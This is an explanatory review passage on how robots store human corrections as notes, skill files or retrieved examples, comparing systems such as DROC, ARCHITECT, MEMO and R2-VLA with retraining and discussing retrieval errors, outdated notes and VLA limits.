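On five tabletop tasks, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction. After two rounds with different objects or positions, DROC needed few or none. But three of the researchers gave the corrections, and they knew what the system could interpret.

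Zha and colleagues also tested whether corrections to a plan helped with related tasks. DROC needed an average of 0 to 0.67 corrections on the new tasks, depending on the kind of knowledge involved. A version that stored whole plans without extracting the general lesson needed 1 to 1.5. Both versions had a memory, so the difference measures the benefit of extracting the lesson. The numbers are rough because each scenario had only three trials.

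### Turning a correction into a skill file

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a program that calls existing tools, including an object detector, a grasp generator and a motion planner. The model also receives a record of how the last program ran, which helps it find the line that caused a failure.

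In one example, a person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf" and not to let go too high. From this, the model wrote a skill file called "Guarded Place on Surface", which explains when to use the skill, gives sample code and lists mistakes to avoid. The code lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimeters, stops it when it meets a force of 5 newtons, and then opens it.

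The file applies to any object and any surface, although the person mentioned only a box and a shelf. The model added the 5 newtons and the advice about soft surfaces. These details may be right, but they are guesses, and they go into the library alongside what the person said.

Before writing its next program, the model receives every skill file in the library. ARCHITECT has no separate retrieval step.

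The researchers tested the system on eight tasks with a real robot arm, after up to five practice rollouts with one correction each. The final programs succeeded in 65 of 80 trials when an expert gave the corrections and in 30 when a vision-language model did. A person could see, for example, that the gripper was releasing an object too high, which is hard to judge from camera images.

### The 2026 user study

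Six participants each did two tasks with ARCHITECT. In the first, the robot had to place a cup upright on a table, and in the second, a box of pasta upright on a shelf. The researchers chose these tasks because similar things go wrong in both: the object can slip, hit something on the way, or fall over when the robot lets go.

Each participant went through six conditions, with human corrections and the skill library switched on or off. A vision-language model checked each step from the camera images. If a step failed in a condition with corrections, the participant said what to change, and the system updated a skill file and wrote a new program. In the final round, the system could reuse skills from the cup task on the pasta box.

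| Pasta box task | No stored skills | Skills from the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without corrections | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Average corrections per trial, when allowed | 4.67 | 0.83 |

If each participant did one trial of each kind, the second row means 28 corrections without the stored skills and 5 with them. Three participants didn't need to correct the robot at all. Chen, Jain and colleagues report that this reduction didn't lower the success rate. They don't give the success rate with corrections in the text, so the study is better evidence for the value of stored skills than of live corrections.

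The reduction in corrections is statistically significant (p = 0.036), although some of it could come from participants getting better at giving corrections. Practice can't explain the four successes in the first row, because nobody gave corrections in those trials. But there were only six participants. If the skills made no difference, four changes would still all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The true success rate with stored skills could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

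All three participants who had given at least two corrections on the cup task succeeded with the pasta box. Two of the three who had given only one correction failed. The researchers point out that the grasp generator is unreliable, so the robot sometimes grasped the cup well by luck. The participant then had nothing to correct, and the library contained no advice for the next bad grasp.

### Speed and number of corrections

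A stored note can affect the robot's next attempt. Updating a policy's weights takes longer. Chen, Jain and colleagues say that adapting a seven-billion-parameter VLA takes hours of computing on dedicated hardware, even with efficient methods.

Storing corrections as notes also seems to require fewer of them than retraining does. ARCHITECT's participants each gave a handful of corrections, while YAY Robot's training used hundreds or thousands of corrected segments. However, ARCHITECT starts with a language model that can already write robot code, so much of this difference may come from the model rather than from storing text.

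Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) compared storing corrections as text with retraining in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*. Thirty-five people without technical expertise taught simulated robots by chatting with PaLM 2, a language model that wrote code specifying what the robot should achieve. The researchers then built one system that retrieved relevant examples from 299 successful conversations and added them to the prompt, and another that fine-tuned the model on all 299.

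| Model | Successful sessions on unseen tasks | Unseen tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 81.5% |
| With retrieval | 51.9% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 66.3% | 88.9% |

Retrieval raised the overall success rate, but the model solved fewer distinct tasks. The researchers suggest that retrieval helps more with tasks similar to the stored ones than with new ones.

The fine-tuned model had other advantages. Before answering, it predicted several ways the conversation could continue and chose the shortest one that led to success. It also learned to respond to everyone the way it had responded to the most successful teachers, and removing this feature lowered performance by 10.5 points in a test with two of the five robots. The retrieval system used whole conversations instead of distilled notes. The result therefore favors fine-tuning for this older model, but a current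 model with well-written notes might narrow the gap.

Developers can also combine stored corrections with retraining. *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* (2024) describes agents that initially retrieve stored examples, which developers can later use to fine-tune a model.

### Retrieving the wrong note

A stored correction is useless if the system doesn't retrieve it, and retrieving an irrelevant one can do harm. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, which describes a system called MEMO. Twenty people gave MEMO 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks. MEMO also stores code from successful attempts, and a language model then merges related corrections and discards those that contradict that code.

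On five new simulated tasks, MEMO succeeded in 78% of trials without further help, compared with 42% when the researchers left out the merging step. On "pour the can", the rates were 100% and 40%. Without merging, the system retrieved corrections unrelated to pouring, which led the language model to write worse code.

A version of DROC with the same corrections succeeded in 40% of trials according to a caption, but 28% according to the text. The 40% figure is more likely to be correct, because 28% is close to the success rate of about 30% for a system with no corrections.

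On a real robot arm, people could give up to five more corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts with an average of 1.5 corrections. The DROC version succeeded in 60% with an average of 2.8. MEMO's stored corrections came from simulation, so at least some of what people taught it carried over to the real robot.

ARCHITECT avoids retrieval errors by loading the whole library, which is practical while the library is small. Christie and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform worse as their input gets longer, so a robot that many people have corrected for months would probably need to retrieve only relevant entries or merge them.

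### Inspecting and deleting what the robot learned

Anyone who can read the skill file for placing objects can see the 5-newton threshold and change it, or delete the file so that the next program won't include that advice. A retrained policy has no separate part that holds one correction, so the dependable way to remove a correction is to retrain without it.

Once a language model has merged several people's corrections into one note, deleting a single correction is harder because developers need the originals.

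Notes can also go out of date. For example, DROC stored the fact that the white shelf was full. DROC updates its record of an object after the robot acts on it, but if a person clears the shelf while the robot is off, the note becomes wrong.

The system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) does some of this maintenance itself. It counts how often each skill is used and how often it succeeds, and demotes skills that keep failing. It also merges, rewrites or removes redundant lessons. Success counts can reveal a bad grasp, but they can't reveal an outdated preference, because a robot still completes its task when it brings milk to someone who now wants coke.

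### Policies that learn actions end to end

DROC, ARCHITECT and MEMO all build behavior from plans and programs, so their results may not carry over to a VLA. The skill file for the pasta box works because ARCHITECT has a function that lowers the gripper until it meets resistance. A VLA has no such function to call, so it can follow the same advice only if it has learned to connect the words with the right movement.

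Notes may still help a planner that gives commands to a VLA. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model summarize ten earlier rollouts of a task. Giving this summary to the planner improved performance, but summaries of the current rollout had no effect or hurt performance slightly. The notes came from the robot's own experience rather than from people's corrections.

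The VLA also has to follow the planner's commands. When the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, it became less responsive to others, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. *Harness VLA* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its planner uses stored rules about successes and failures, and calls an unchanged VLA for the parts of a task that involve difficult contact.

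R2-VLA, the system in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* by Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), gives stored corrections to the VLA itself, as images and expert actions rather than sentences. It retrieves similar examples while the robot works. The VLA's weights stay fixed during use, but the researchers first had to train it to use retrieved examples.

Even a VLA trained this way can fail to use a relevant example. In one simulated rollout without expert help, the VLA retrieved demonstrations of the right task (putting a bowl on a cabinet) but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet. R2-VLA therefore predicts when the VLA's action is likely to be wrong and requests an action from an expert instead. As these corrections accumulated, the robot succeeded more often and requested help less often. The expert was another trained policy, so the experiment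 didn't test whether a VLA could learn from a stored sentence like "grasp the cup from the top".
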